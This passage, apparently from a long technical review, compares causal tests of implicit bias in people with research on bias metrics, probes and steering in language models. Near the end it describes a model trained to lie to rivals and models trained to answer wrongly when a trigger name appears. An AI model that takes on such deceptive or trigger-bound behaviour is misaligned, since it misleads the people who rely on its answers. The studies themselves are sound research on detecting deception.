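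With probes, the simplest case is steering along the probe's own direction, which raises the reading by arithmetic. Retraining can change the reading more subtly. If it halves v for every message and doubles the strength of every connection that reads v, the model behaves as before. But an old probe that computes σ(4v) now gives a message whose v was 1 before retraining a reading of 0.88, down from 0.98. The drop comes only from the change of scale, though it could be mistaken for the model becoming less sure of the danger. A new probe, trained after the retraining, would separate the messages as well as the old one did. It serves the same purpose as the second test in the attention experiment.

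### An inert target

In the original network, v has no effect on the alarm. Forscher and colleagues consider a similar possibility for people, the "scar" interpretation. When two concepts often occur together in someone's surroundings, the pairing leaves an association that has little causal effect of its own. Scores could still predict behavior, because the same surroundings shape both. Forscher and colleagues compare these scores to life expectancy, which helps to predict other outcomes in a population without causing them. If they are right, changing the surroundings or teaching people to resist their influence would be more effective than working on the associations.

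Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, defend the milder view that bias on an implicit test reflects a person's social environment. Forscher and colleagues describe this "bias of crowds" model as one in which associations depend mostly on the situation but still add up across people and time to affect behavior.

Both accounts fit an odd pattern that Gawronski points out. Individual scores are unstable, with an average correlation of .54 between tests one to two months apart, yet six-year-olds show about the same average bias as adults. Individual scores ought to be steadier if biases were lasting traits acquired in childhood. But if scores mostly reflect people's surroundings, each person's score can fluctuate from week to week while children and adults in the same culture have similar averages.

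The scar interpretation is hard to reconcile with some other findings, as those who proposed it admit. Scores and behavior are more weakly related in people with better working memory. That makes sense if working memory helps people restrain an impulse, but under the scar interpretation the association is inert and produces no impulse to restrain. The interpretation also does not explain why mediation tests have succeeded for newly formed attitudes.

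### What a mediation test assumes

The mediation test multiplies a, the effect of the procedure on the score, by b, the link between the score and behavior. Random assignment protects only a from confounding.

If people's surroundings influence both their scores and their behavior, and correlate at .30 with each, then scores and behavior will correlate at .30 × .30 = .09 even if neither affects the other. Forscher and colleagues found the same correlation across their experiments. If a procedure also shifts the scores, the product ab will be positive without any mediation.

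Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in an association raises biased behavior by 0.20 standard deviations, while the same increase in an unmeasured opposing process lowers it by 0.40. If the two correlate at .50 among people who received the same procedure, the estimate of b is 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0. So to hide mediation, an opposing process must rise and fall with the association scores from one person to the next, as well as cancel the procedure's average effect on behavior.

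Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, argue that experiments improve on purely observational studies of mediation but warn that even experiments cannot remove some threats to valid inference. In the toy network, v and the alarm score correlate at .98, so estimating b from that correlation would make v seem very important. Setting v directly and observing y shows that b is zero.

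### How much the null result shows

How large an indirect effect should Forscher and colleagues have expected? Their direct and indirect attempts to weaken associations each moved scores by 0.23 standard deviations. With two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a correlation between procedure and score of

r = d/√(d² + 4) = 0.23/√(0.23² + 4) ≈ .114

Multiplying by .09, the correlation between scores and behavior, gives an effect on behavior of about r = .01. An experiment that compares the behavior of a treated and an untreated group has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual threshold of p = .05, if its size is about

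N ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)²/r²

For the unrounded value, .0103, that means about 74,000 people.

A mediation test needs far fewer people. Kenny and Judd (2014) found in *Power Anomalies in Testing Mediation* that a test of the indirect effect can be much more powerful than a test of the total effect, even when the two effects are the same size. One common version checks whether a and b each differ from zero, and correlations of .114 and .09 are both much easier to detect than one of .01. About 1,100 people would give an 80% chance that both reach significance.

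The 571 samples in the meta-analysis averaged 153 people. One sample of that size would have about a 6% chance of passing the same test. The mediation analysis seems to have had enough people, about 9,600 if its 63 samples were of average size. But those samples covered many different behaviors and seven kinds of procedure, including threats, which barely changed the scores. The average of ab across such different studies need not equal the average a times the average b.

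The mediation test can't distinguish a weak cause from no cause, however many people take part. If associations are a weak cause of behavior, ab should be about .01. If they have no effect on it and people's surroundings produce the whole correlation of .09, ab should also be about .01. The procedure's effect on behavior does differ between the two cases. If the procedure affects behavior only through the association, that effect is .01 in the first case and zero in the second, and it takes 74,000 people to tell them apart.

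So the null result cannot distinguish no effect from a weak one, but it is more informative about strong effects. Kurdi and colleagues found a correlation of .37 between scores and behavior for closely matched measures. If the causal link were that strong, the same procedures would change behavior by about r = .04, and 4,400 people would be enough to detect that.

Correcting for noise in the implicit test roughly doubles the expected effect on behavior, to r = .02, but a study would still need about 19,000 people to detect it.

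Directly weakening an association was the only procedure that clearly reduced both scores and biased behavior, but it reduced biased behavior more than the change in scores would explain. The reduction was 0.10 standard deviations. If the procedure worked only by changing scores, we would expect 0.02, or 0.04 after correcting for noise. The confidence interval includes both expected values, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, most of the effect on behavior did not come through the change in scores.

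### The dispute over implicit bias and behavior

Most of the evidence that implicit bias affects behavior is correlational. Forscher and colleagues list five meta-analyses, and the later ones found weaker correlations. The average was .27 in a 2009 review by Greenwald and others and .28 in a 2012 review, but .14, .15 and .10 in the reviews that followed. Implicit scores therefore account for between 1% and 8% of the variance in behavior. Gawronski stresses that every published meta-analysis has found a positive average correlation and that no theory in the field predicts a strong one across all conditions. Both points are fair, but the scar interpretation also predicts a positive correlation.

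Gawronski also replies to an earlier, unpublished version of the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues. He objects that many of its behaviors did not match the implicit tests, and that some procedures may have changed scores by affecting executive control. His example is mental depletion, which was among the most effective procedures for changing scores but seems more likely to weaken people's control than to make them more biased. However, no depletion study in the published version measured behavior, so the example doesn't explain the missing effect on behavior. His objection is stronger for procedures that gave people a goal, some of which told participants how to fake the test.

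The newest evidence comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Axt and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, gave 2,114 White Americans several implicit tests, questionnaires about their racial attitudes and laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. After correcting for measurement error, the implicit tests explained about 2.5% of the variance in discrimination beyond what the questionnaires explained, while the questionnaires explained about 45%. The results gave some support to Gawronski's view that conditions matter, since the implicit tests predicted discrimination better among people with weaker executive function and less motivation to control prejudice.

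Even the 2.5% depends on a choice in the statistical model. *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a critique on the psychology blog Replication Index, points out that two of the four implicit tests contributed little to the model's estimate of "implicit attitude". The other two were versions of the IAT, one with Black and White faces and one with only Black faces. Scores on such similar tasks agree partly because the tasks demand the same skills, but the model treated all of that agreement as attitude. Once the critique allowed for this overlap, a model with a single attitude behind all 12 implicit, explicit and behavioral measures fitted the data well. In another version of the model, the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes rose from .41 to .74. That is still clearly below 1, so the critique weakens the case for a separate implicit attitude but does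 not refute it.

Defenders of the research also argue that small effects add up. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek made this argument in 2015, and the legal scholar Jerry Kang has made it since. If a career has ten stages, and bias lowers someone's chance of passing each from 50% to 49%, that person is 18% less likely to get through all ten. The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if the associations have some effect on each decision, which is the point in dispute.

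In 2019 Gawronski thought it premature to dismiss implicit bias as irrelevant to discrimination, but he has since become more critical of the tests. Corneille and Gawronski (2024), in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures*, conclude that researchers are usually better off asking people directly. When a team led by Adam Hahn asked participants to predict their own pattern of IAT scores for several social groups, the predictions and the results had a median correlation of about .65. This counts against the claim that implicit tests reach attitudes people don't know they have.

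Moreau objected to the 2024 article, and Corneille and Gawronski (2025) answer him in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'*. Moreau argued that unstable scores are a fault only in a test of stable traits, and that implicit tests might be good at catching passing states of mind. Corneille and Gawronski accept the first point but answer that anyone who wants to predict later behavior needs a stable score. On the second, they know of no evidence that implicit tests measure passing states better than questionnaires do. Moreau also thought it unfair to compare the two kinds of measure on prediction, because implicit tests aim at broad attitudes outside awareness. Corneille and Gawronski reply that the evidence doesn't show implicit tests capturing anything unconscious. This dispute is about which instrument measures attitudes better, but a questionnaire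 that predicts discrimination well, like an implicit test, may not measure the cause of discrimination.

To settle the causal question, Forscher and colleagues want a procedure that strongly and unmistakably changes the associations themselves, preferably in several areas of life. They suggest starting with politics, where implicit scores, stated opinions and behavior are more closely related than for race. Even if behavior then changed along with the associations, they would call the result supportive but not definitive, because the link between the two would still be correlational.

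## Correlational studies of bias scores and biased decisions in models

In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to the vectors that language software uses to represent words, and called their version the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Other researchers then spent several years lowering WEAT scores, much as psychologists had done with the IAT, and assumed that this would make applications fairer.

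### The Word Embedding Association Test

A *word embedding* gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely the words are associated. WEAT uses these cosines where the IAT uses response times.

The test needs two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words and female words. Each target word w gets a score:

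s(w) = average cos(w, male words) − average cos(w, female words)

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (average s of career words − average s of family words) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Suppose "office" has a cosine of 0.50 with "he" and 0.30 with "she", so its s is 0.20. If s is 0.10 for "salary", −0.10 for "home" and −0.20 for "wedding", the average is 0.15 for "office" and "salary" and −0.15 for "home" and "wedding". The averages differ by 0.30 and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so d is 0.30/0.158, or 1.9.

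A WEAT d of 1.9 isn't comparable to a d of 1.9 in an experiment on people, which would be an enormous effect. WEAT divides by the spread of all the target words together, not by the spread within each group, so its d can't exceed 2. It also ignores the absolute size of the associations. If all four scores were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.9. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

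Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* that the ten original WEAT tests copied IATs to show that word vectors contain the same associations as people's responses. Researchers later began using WEAT to predict bias in software, and developed methods to "debias" embeddings, for example by finding a gender direction and removing it. They assumed that fairer vectors would make fairer applications, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this.

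### Word vectors and the applications built on them

Researchers call a bias score computed from the vectors alone, such as WEAT, an *intrinsic* metric. An *extrinsic* metric measures bias in an application, usually as a gap in performance between groups of people.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested two applications. The first was coreference resolution, which works out who a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a system that relies on stereotypes may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The second was hate speech detection in English and Spanish, where they compared precision (the share of flagged messages that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful messages that the system flags) for messages aimed at different groups.

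They made embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving the trained vectors directly. For each embedding, they computed WEAT, trained an application on the vectors and measured the application's performance gap. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT and the performance gap held in all conditions. In coreference resolution, the two had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings were trained with word2vec and none when they were trained with fastText. In Spanish hate speech detection, neither gender bias nor bias against migrants showed an overall trend.

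In English hate speech detection, WEAT and the recall gap rose and fell together when the researchers changed the vectors directly, but moved in opposite directions when they changed the training text. A lower WEAT score could therefore accompany either a smaller or a larger recall gap, depending on how the researchers had lowered it.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the two metrics had measured different biases, a mismatch that Gawronski blames for some weak correlations in people. The standard WEAT lists cover careers and family, mathematics and art, or science and art, whereas the coreference test covers particular jobs, such as physician and secretary. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered coreference the closest possible match to WEAT because both tests use career words.

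Katô and Miyao computed WEAT with the job titles and pronouns from the coreference test itself. Across 45 embeddings for each algorithm, the correlations with bias in coreference were between .83 and .91. With the standard word lists, the correlations were between −.22 and .11.

Better measurement may not fully explain the correlation, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to decide which vectors to change. In the matched condition, they moved "physician" towards or away from "he" in the vectors that the coreference system uses, so both links of the inference were in place. The score also couldn't replace testing the application, because even at a matched WEAT score of zero, the coreference system performed about 0.1 better (on a scale from 0 to 1) on stereotypical sentences.

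Matching barely changed the correlations for hate speech detection, which stayed between −.23 and .33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word alone doesn't make a message hateful, so the detector's decision depends on much more than the associations of single words.

### Debiased language models

Language models add another complication, because developers often train them further for a particular task. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied seven models that fill in missing words, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They applied three debiasing methods to each, for a total of 28 models including the originals. Their intrinsic metrics measured how often a model gave a stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its opposite. These metrics use the model's output probabilities, so they are not strictly internal measures, but people used them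 for the same purpose as WEAT.

All three debiasing methods lowered the intrinsic scores. Kaneko and colleagues then trained the models for three tasks. Bias generally fell when the models judged how similar two sentences are, but rose when they predicted people's occupations from their biographies and when they decided whether one sentence follows from another. The models' rankings by intrinsic bias agreed only weakly with their rankings by bias on the tasks. After the task training, the rank correlations ranged from −.17 to .38, and only one of the nine was statistically significant.

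Bias increased during the extra training in both the debiased and the original models. One possible explanation is bias in the new training data. In the data for the sentence-inference task, for example, masculine words were about two and a half times as common as feminine ones. So debiasing may have had a real effect that later training reversed, much as the immediate changes in people's IAT scores disappeared within days.

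Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, worked in the other direction, reducing bias in the task's training data and then looking for changes inside RoBERTa. They measured these changes with CEAT, a version of WEAT for vectors that depend on the sentence, and with *compression*, which measures how easily a probe can learn to read gender from the activations.

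Compression tracked application bias much better than CEAT did. In coreference resolution, it explained 82% of the variance in the performance gap, compared with 25% for CEAT. This may again be because the two measures were more closely matched, since Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the same data as the application bias.

Occupation prediction was less straightforward. Each bias figure below is a correlation, across occupations, between the percentage of women in an occupation and how much better the model recognizes that occupation for women than for men. For the last column, Orgad and colleagues kept the language model fixed and retrained only the final classification layer on the original, biased data.

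| Training data | Compression | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by removing biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women cut the bias by more than half but had no significant effect on compression, which measures how easily gender can be read from the activations. When the last layer was retrained on biased data, most of the bias returned. Deleting names and gendered words made gender much harder to read from the activations but barely reduced the bias.

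A model's decisions can change even when its activations stay fixed. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a classifier on top of it. Training the classifier on balanced data still reduced the bias, because it learned to use the same activations differently.

### Association tests for chatbots

Developers of many recent models don't release the weights or activations, so researchers have begun to run the association test through prompts. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two names or groups beside each word. The score adds the share of words in each category that received the stereotypical label, then subtracts 1. If a model gives 3 of 7 wedding words to Julia and 6 of 7 office words to Ben, it scores 3/7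 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. A perfectly stereotypical answer scores 1, and an even split scores 0.

One of the models, GPT-4, had looked almost unbiased on standard benchmarks. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. In one association test, however, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". The eight models showed bias on average for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

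Bai and colleagues also had models make decisions. In one task, a model wrote profiles of Julia and Ben and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. The models' decisions were biased too, though less strongly than their associations. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision rose by a factor of 2.68 for each one-point increase in the association score, so a probability of 50% would rise to about 73%.

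This is a much closer connection than most earlier studies found, but the study's design made a close connection more likely. The decisions deliberately mirrored the association tests, and GPT-4 completed both tasks in the same prompt, so the associations it had just written could have influenced its decision. The association score also measures GPT-4's output rather than its internal representations. Bai and colleagues could not access GPT-4's internal vectors, so they used separate embedding models from the same company as a substitute. Bias in those embeddings predicted GPT-4's decisions less well than the word associations did.

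The connection largely disappeared in a study that gave models relevant evidence about each person. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some typical of the country's elite. When asked to guess a person's school or university from the surname alone, seven of the eight guessed high-status institutions significantly more often for elite surnames than for common ones. The models also scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with the same applicant presented under different surnames.

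Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points out of 100, but the surname changed its scores by only a hundredth of a point on average. The results for five models ruled out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Results for the other three were less precise or borderline.

Across the eight models, association and decision bias correlated at .20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −.59 to .79, so this correlation alone is very weak evidence either way. A correlation is also hard to detect when nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The five equivalence results are better evidence that a strong association need not affect a decision.

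The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of decisions. Bai and colleagues had models choose between two people with little other information, and found less bias when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. Abdullah X's models scored applicants individually and had four kinds of relevant evidence about each.

A small bias in probabilities can also become a large one in decisions. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, studied models that assign a probability to each option, after which software acts on the most probable one. If such a model gave an option a probability of 0.59 every time, the software would act on that option every time. Havinga asked one of the models, clef-flash, whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that gave no clue to the child's gender. It gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but of its top answers that named a gender, 89%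 were "girl".

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word association test with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The study did not test decisions, so it is unknown whether Claude's also became fairer.

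### From many models to one

An auditor can use a correlation across models to decide which models to examine first, but not to predict what will happen when someone changes the score in one model. Stereotyped training text may shape both the scores and the decisions, just as people's surroundings may shape both their IAT scores and their behavior.

The correlation can also have the wrong sign. Suppose three models have association scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the association causes each model's decisions to favor men. The gap in favor of men, in percentage points, is 30 times the score in the first model, 10 times in the second and 3⅓ times in the third. The gaps are then 6, 4 and 2 points, and the correlation between score and gap is −1. Halving the association in any of the models would halve its gap, but someone comparing the models would conclude that stronger associations make decisions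 fairer.

Comparing a model's activations with its outputs has a similar limitation. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses activations to score how expert a model represents its user to be. These scores varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of the model's replies did, and the paper concludes that tests of behavior underestimate the associations inside models. The difference could also mean that the model makes little use of those associations when it sets the reading level.

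To find out which, researchers have to change the activations. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes models that made similar credit decisions for applicants with names associated with different races, even though the difference between the groups in the models' activations grew from layer to layer. A correlational study would have found no gap in the decisions to relate to that difference. But steering the activations towards one group changed the decisions, while steering them towards the other had little effect.

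## Tests of whether models use what probes read

Most tests of whether a model uses what a probe reads follow one design. Researchers steer along the probe's direction, measure how far the answer moves, and compare the result with matched random controls. A common summary is

z = (effect of the probe's direction − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

Suppose pushing along the probe's direction raises the model's preference for the right answer by 0.05, while random pushes raise it by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then z is 2. If the random effects follow a bell curve, about 5% of random directions will have a z beyond ±2.

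Researchers usually measure the preference in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for each possible next token. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

### Steering at different stages of training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints, or copies saved during training. The study covers six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For each of the 48 combinations, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, including one in which distracting cues compete with the answer. Xun then steered the model by adding the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activations.

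The probes worked at every model size and checkpoint, with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the same directions did no better or worse than steering in random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. It made the right answer less likely in four of the other five, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, and helped only in the largest model at step 8,000. About two of the 48 results would fall beyond ±2 by chance alone, so chance could explain the single success, but four failures clustered so early are harder to attribute to chance.

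Xun concludes that a variable becomes readable long before it affects the output, and that larger models don't close the gap. The early checkpoints are weak evidence for this, because the models had hardly any decision to change. At step 1,000, the largest model's own answer scores matched the correct labels with an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. By the last checkpoint its AUROC was 0.909, but the z-scores for the six sizes still ranged only from −0.60 to 1.22. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models supported the same conclusion, but under the study's own rules two sizes could provide only weak support.

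A null result may also mean that the push was too small. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat over a fixed range of strengths, but never gives the range. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports typical activation lengths of 83 at layer 8 and 860 at layer 40 in Gemma-2-9B, a different model. A push of length one would change those activations by about 1% and 0.1%. A flat effect would therefore be much stronger evidence against this explanation if the range reached several hundred than if it ran from 0.5 to 2. The random control doesn't help here, because a small enough push has no visible effect in any direction.

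The push can also be compared with the normal size of the activations along the probe's own direction, which Xun does report. In the largest model, this component grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length one was therefore about 26 times the normal component at step 1,000 and still nearly half of it at the end. Yet it never changed the answer score by more than 0.016 in any model. If the response is linear, even a push of 4.3, enough to move an activation from −2.16 to 2.16, would change the score by less than 0.07. That would shift an even choice between two answers to less than 52 to 48. This comparison makes the null result look sturdier, but the estimate for the larger push assumes a linear response, which only results at the missing strengths could confirm.

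Xun's explanation of the gap is less convincing. Xun divides the effect of the push by the size of the normal component, gets about 0.1% in the three largest models, and infers that the output depends less and less on the probe's direction. But by the first-order rule, the effect of a fixed-length push depends on the slope of the output, not on how widely the activations vary. The component grew as much as 57-fold during training while the push stayed the same, so the ratio would have fallen even if the model's use of the direction had not changed.

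### Taking a truth probe apart

A direction can mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested for this in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and took a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. To split the probe's direction, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, with only a small fraction active at once.

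The researchers ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how fast the model's answer changes with each feature's strength (the gradient). Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both lists. They then removed sets of 16 features, counted how many answers flipped between "true" and "false", and recorded the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe's reading |
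|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading about three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. A researcher who compared the two sets by the probe's reading alone would have chosen the set that flipped fewer answers.

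Alignment does poorly because it ignores how active a feature is. Suppose one feature's direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the probe's weights, and the feature has a strength of 0.1. A second feature has a dot product of 0.3 and a strength of 5. The first adds 0.09 to the probe's reading and the second adds 1.5, yet alignment ranks the first higher. The most effective set in the table came from a method that uses both quantities.

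The random control matches the other sets in the number of features but not in the size of the change, because most random features are inactive and removing them does almost nothing. The comparison between the aligned set and the set high on both rankings is more informative. Removing the aligned set flipped fewer answers even though it was a larger change, since the aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and those in the other set made up 5.7%.

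The title suggests a wider gap than the results support. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use some of what this probe reads. In a run of 800 statements, removing the features high on both rankings turned 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing these features changed answers without making the model honest.

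### Information that arrives too late

Steering and removal can produce activations that no ordinary input would. *Activation patching* reduces this problem by copying activations from one ordinary run into another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* applies it to a network that counts black shapes in an image. The network divides the image into patches, computes activations for each patch, and collects the result in an extra summary token.

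In one test, the network is given an image of a single square and answers "one". The experimenters then replace the square's middle-layer activations with those of the same square in an image that also contains a rectangle. The answer changes to "two", though the square is identical in both images. Probes can barely read the count from these middle-layer activations. Probe accuracy passes 90% only in the final layers, where replacing the activations no longer changes the answer.

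The order of computation can explain this. Once the summary token has collected the count, information in the patches can no longer affect the answer, however accurate that information is. Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but patching the token there had no effect, perhaps because later layers were still writing new information into it.

The weakly readable patches did not carry a complete count either. When the original image had four shapes, copying the activations of three of them into an image with one shape never raised the answer to four. A linear probe may also underrate these patches, since later layers can combine their activations in nonlinear ways. The evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of images, but it shows that probe accuracy can be a poor guide to where an intervention will work.

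### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

The way researchers fit a probe can also send it along a direction that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyze probes that predict a number, such as a person's year of birth. The standard method, ordinary least squares, chooses the weights that minimize the squared prediction error. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, that discourages large weights. (Such penalties are known as regularization.) If we describe the activations by directions along which they vary without correlation, the weight on each direction is

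weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares.

The trouble comes from dividing by the variance. Take 625 examples, a target with a standard deviation of 1, and activations with two directions. Along the first, h₁, the activations have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the target. Along the second, h₂, they hardly vary, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and have no real connection to the target. In a sample of 625, however, chance will typically give h₂ a covariance of about 0.001 × 1/√625 = 0.00004. The two weights are then

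| | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.9/1 = 0.9 | 0.00004/0.000001 = 40 |
| Ridge, with λ/n = 0.1 | 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82 | 0.00004/0.100001 ≈ 0.0004 |

The ordinary probe points almost entirely along h₂. This barely hurts its predictions, because h₂ varies so little that even a weight of 40 typically adds only 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 to the reading, but it makes the probe's direction bad for steering. If the model's output is 2h₁, a push of length one along that direction raises the output by only about 0.045, while raising the probe's reading by 40. Ridge regression cuts the weight on h₁ by 9% and the weight on h₂ by a factor of 100,000, so the same push along the ridge probe's direction raises the output by almost exactly 2.

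Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born in the twentieth century. To test a direction, they replaced one person's component along it with another's and checked whether the model's answer moved to the other person's decade of birth. With the ordinary probe's direction, the root-mean-square error was about 3.7 decades, the same as with no swap. With the ridge probe's direction, it fell to 2.7 decades, and with a direction found by optimizing the swaps themselves, it fell to 2.5. Ridge regression therefore found nearly the best single direction, though even the best one gives only partial control.

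Testing the probes on new examples would have revealed the ordinary probe's problem here, since its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people outside its training set. That test didn't reveal the problem in the study's other experiment, which used a small transformer trained on a process simple enough for the researchers to calculate the correct output after any change. The ordinary probe predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe in that experiment, even on new examples, yet steering with it had almost no effect. Sampling noise can't be the cause, because the main version of the experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Some directions with little variance really were related to the target, but the network made no visible use of them.

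The success of these interventions depended partly on tuning, because the researchers tested about a dozen values of λ and kept the one that worked best. Too large a penalty made the swaps in Llama worse again. A swap moves the activations only as far as two people naturally differ, and that distance was about one thirteenth as large along the ordinary probe's direction as along the ridge probe's. This is the right size for testing what the model normally uses, but it doesn't show what a larger push would do. The formula applies to probes that predict numbers, whereas most probes in safety research use logistic regression to sort inputs into classes.

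Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared ways of finding a "truth direction" in Llama 2 models, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gave a probe about as accurate as logistic regression, but its direction had more effect on the model's outputs. They explain that logistic regression tilts its direction away from the one that represents truth to avoid interference from overlapping features, which helps it classify the examples.

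The ridge formula connects the two findings. As the penalty λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to the covariances. For a yes-or-no label, the covariances are proportional to the difference between the two class averages, so the direction of the ridge weights approaches the difference-in-means direction.

Tiwari and colleagues also tried logistic probes with several penalties, and all the probes classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. But the 30 features weighted most heavily by the probe with no penalty were mostly different from the 30 weighted most heavily by the probe with the strongest penalty. Of all the features on either list, only 7% were on both. Several directions can read the same property equally well, so a failed attempt to steer along one of them doesn't show that the model ignores the property.

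### Results with no room to move

A null result is also weak evidence if the outcome was already as low as it could go. Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time.

On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be reading either. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had noted this ambiguity in models that they trained to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Their probes mostly kept tracking the truth, especially in the middle layers. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe tracked the expected answer at the last layer. On rival trials, where the true bit and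 the expected answer always differ, it had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and so 0.994 for the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth.

Jayabahu then steered the lying model along this better probe's direction, with pushes of up to 1.35 times the typical activation length. At most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. This result doesn't settle whether the model uses the direction. The model's honesty towards rivals started at zero, so steering couldn't lower it. Steering could also have made the model more inclined to answer truthfully without changing its answers, and the experiment would have missed this because it only counted answers.

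Pushes of similar size along the ally-trained probe's direction did make some of the lying model's answers truthful, so steering could raise its truthfulness above the floor. Jayabahu also steered a version that had only been instructed to lie, which told rivals the truth about 21% of the time. When the bit was 1, the ally-trained direction moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while the direction from the probe that measured truth better moved it only between 37% and 52%.

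Even this version had a floor effect. Without steering, the model always answered "1" to rivals when the bit was 0, so all its truthful answers to them came when the bit was 1. Steering that merely favored the answer "1" would therefore raise the overall rate of truthful answers without any use of the truth, because the rate on trials where the bit was 0 was already zero and could not fall. In another variant, where the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, the truthful rates for both bit values could rise or fall. Steering along the ally-trained direction raised one and lowered the other, as a simple preference for one answer would.

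The choice of layer mattered as much. At layer 24, pushing the activations along either probe's direction gave complete control of the answers when the push was about as long as the activations themselves. At layer 40, pushes along either direction had at most a slight effect. A test at layer 40 alone would have suggested that neither direction mattered.

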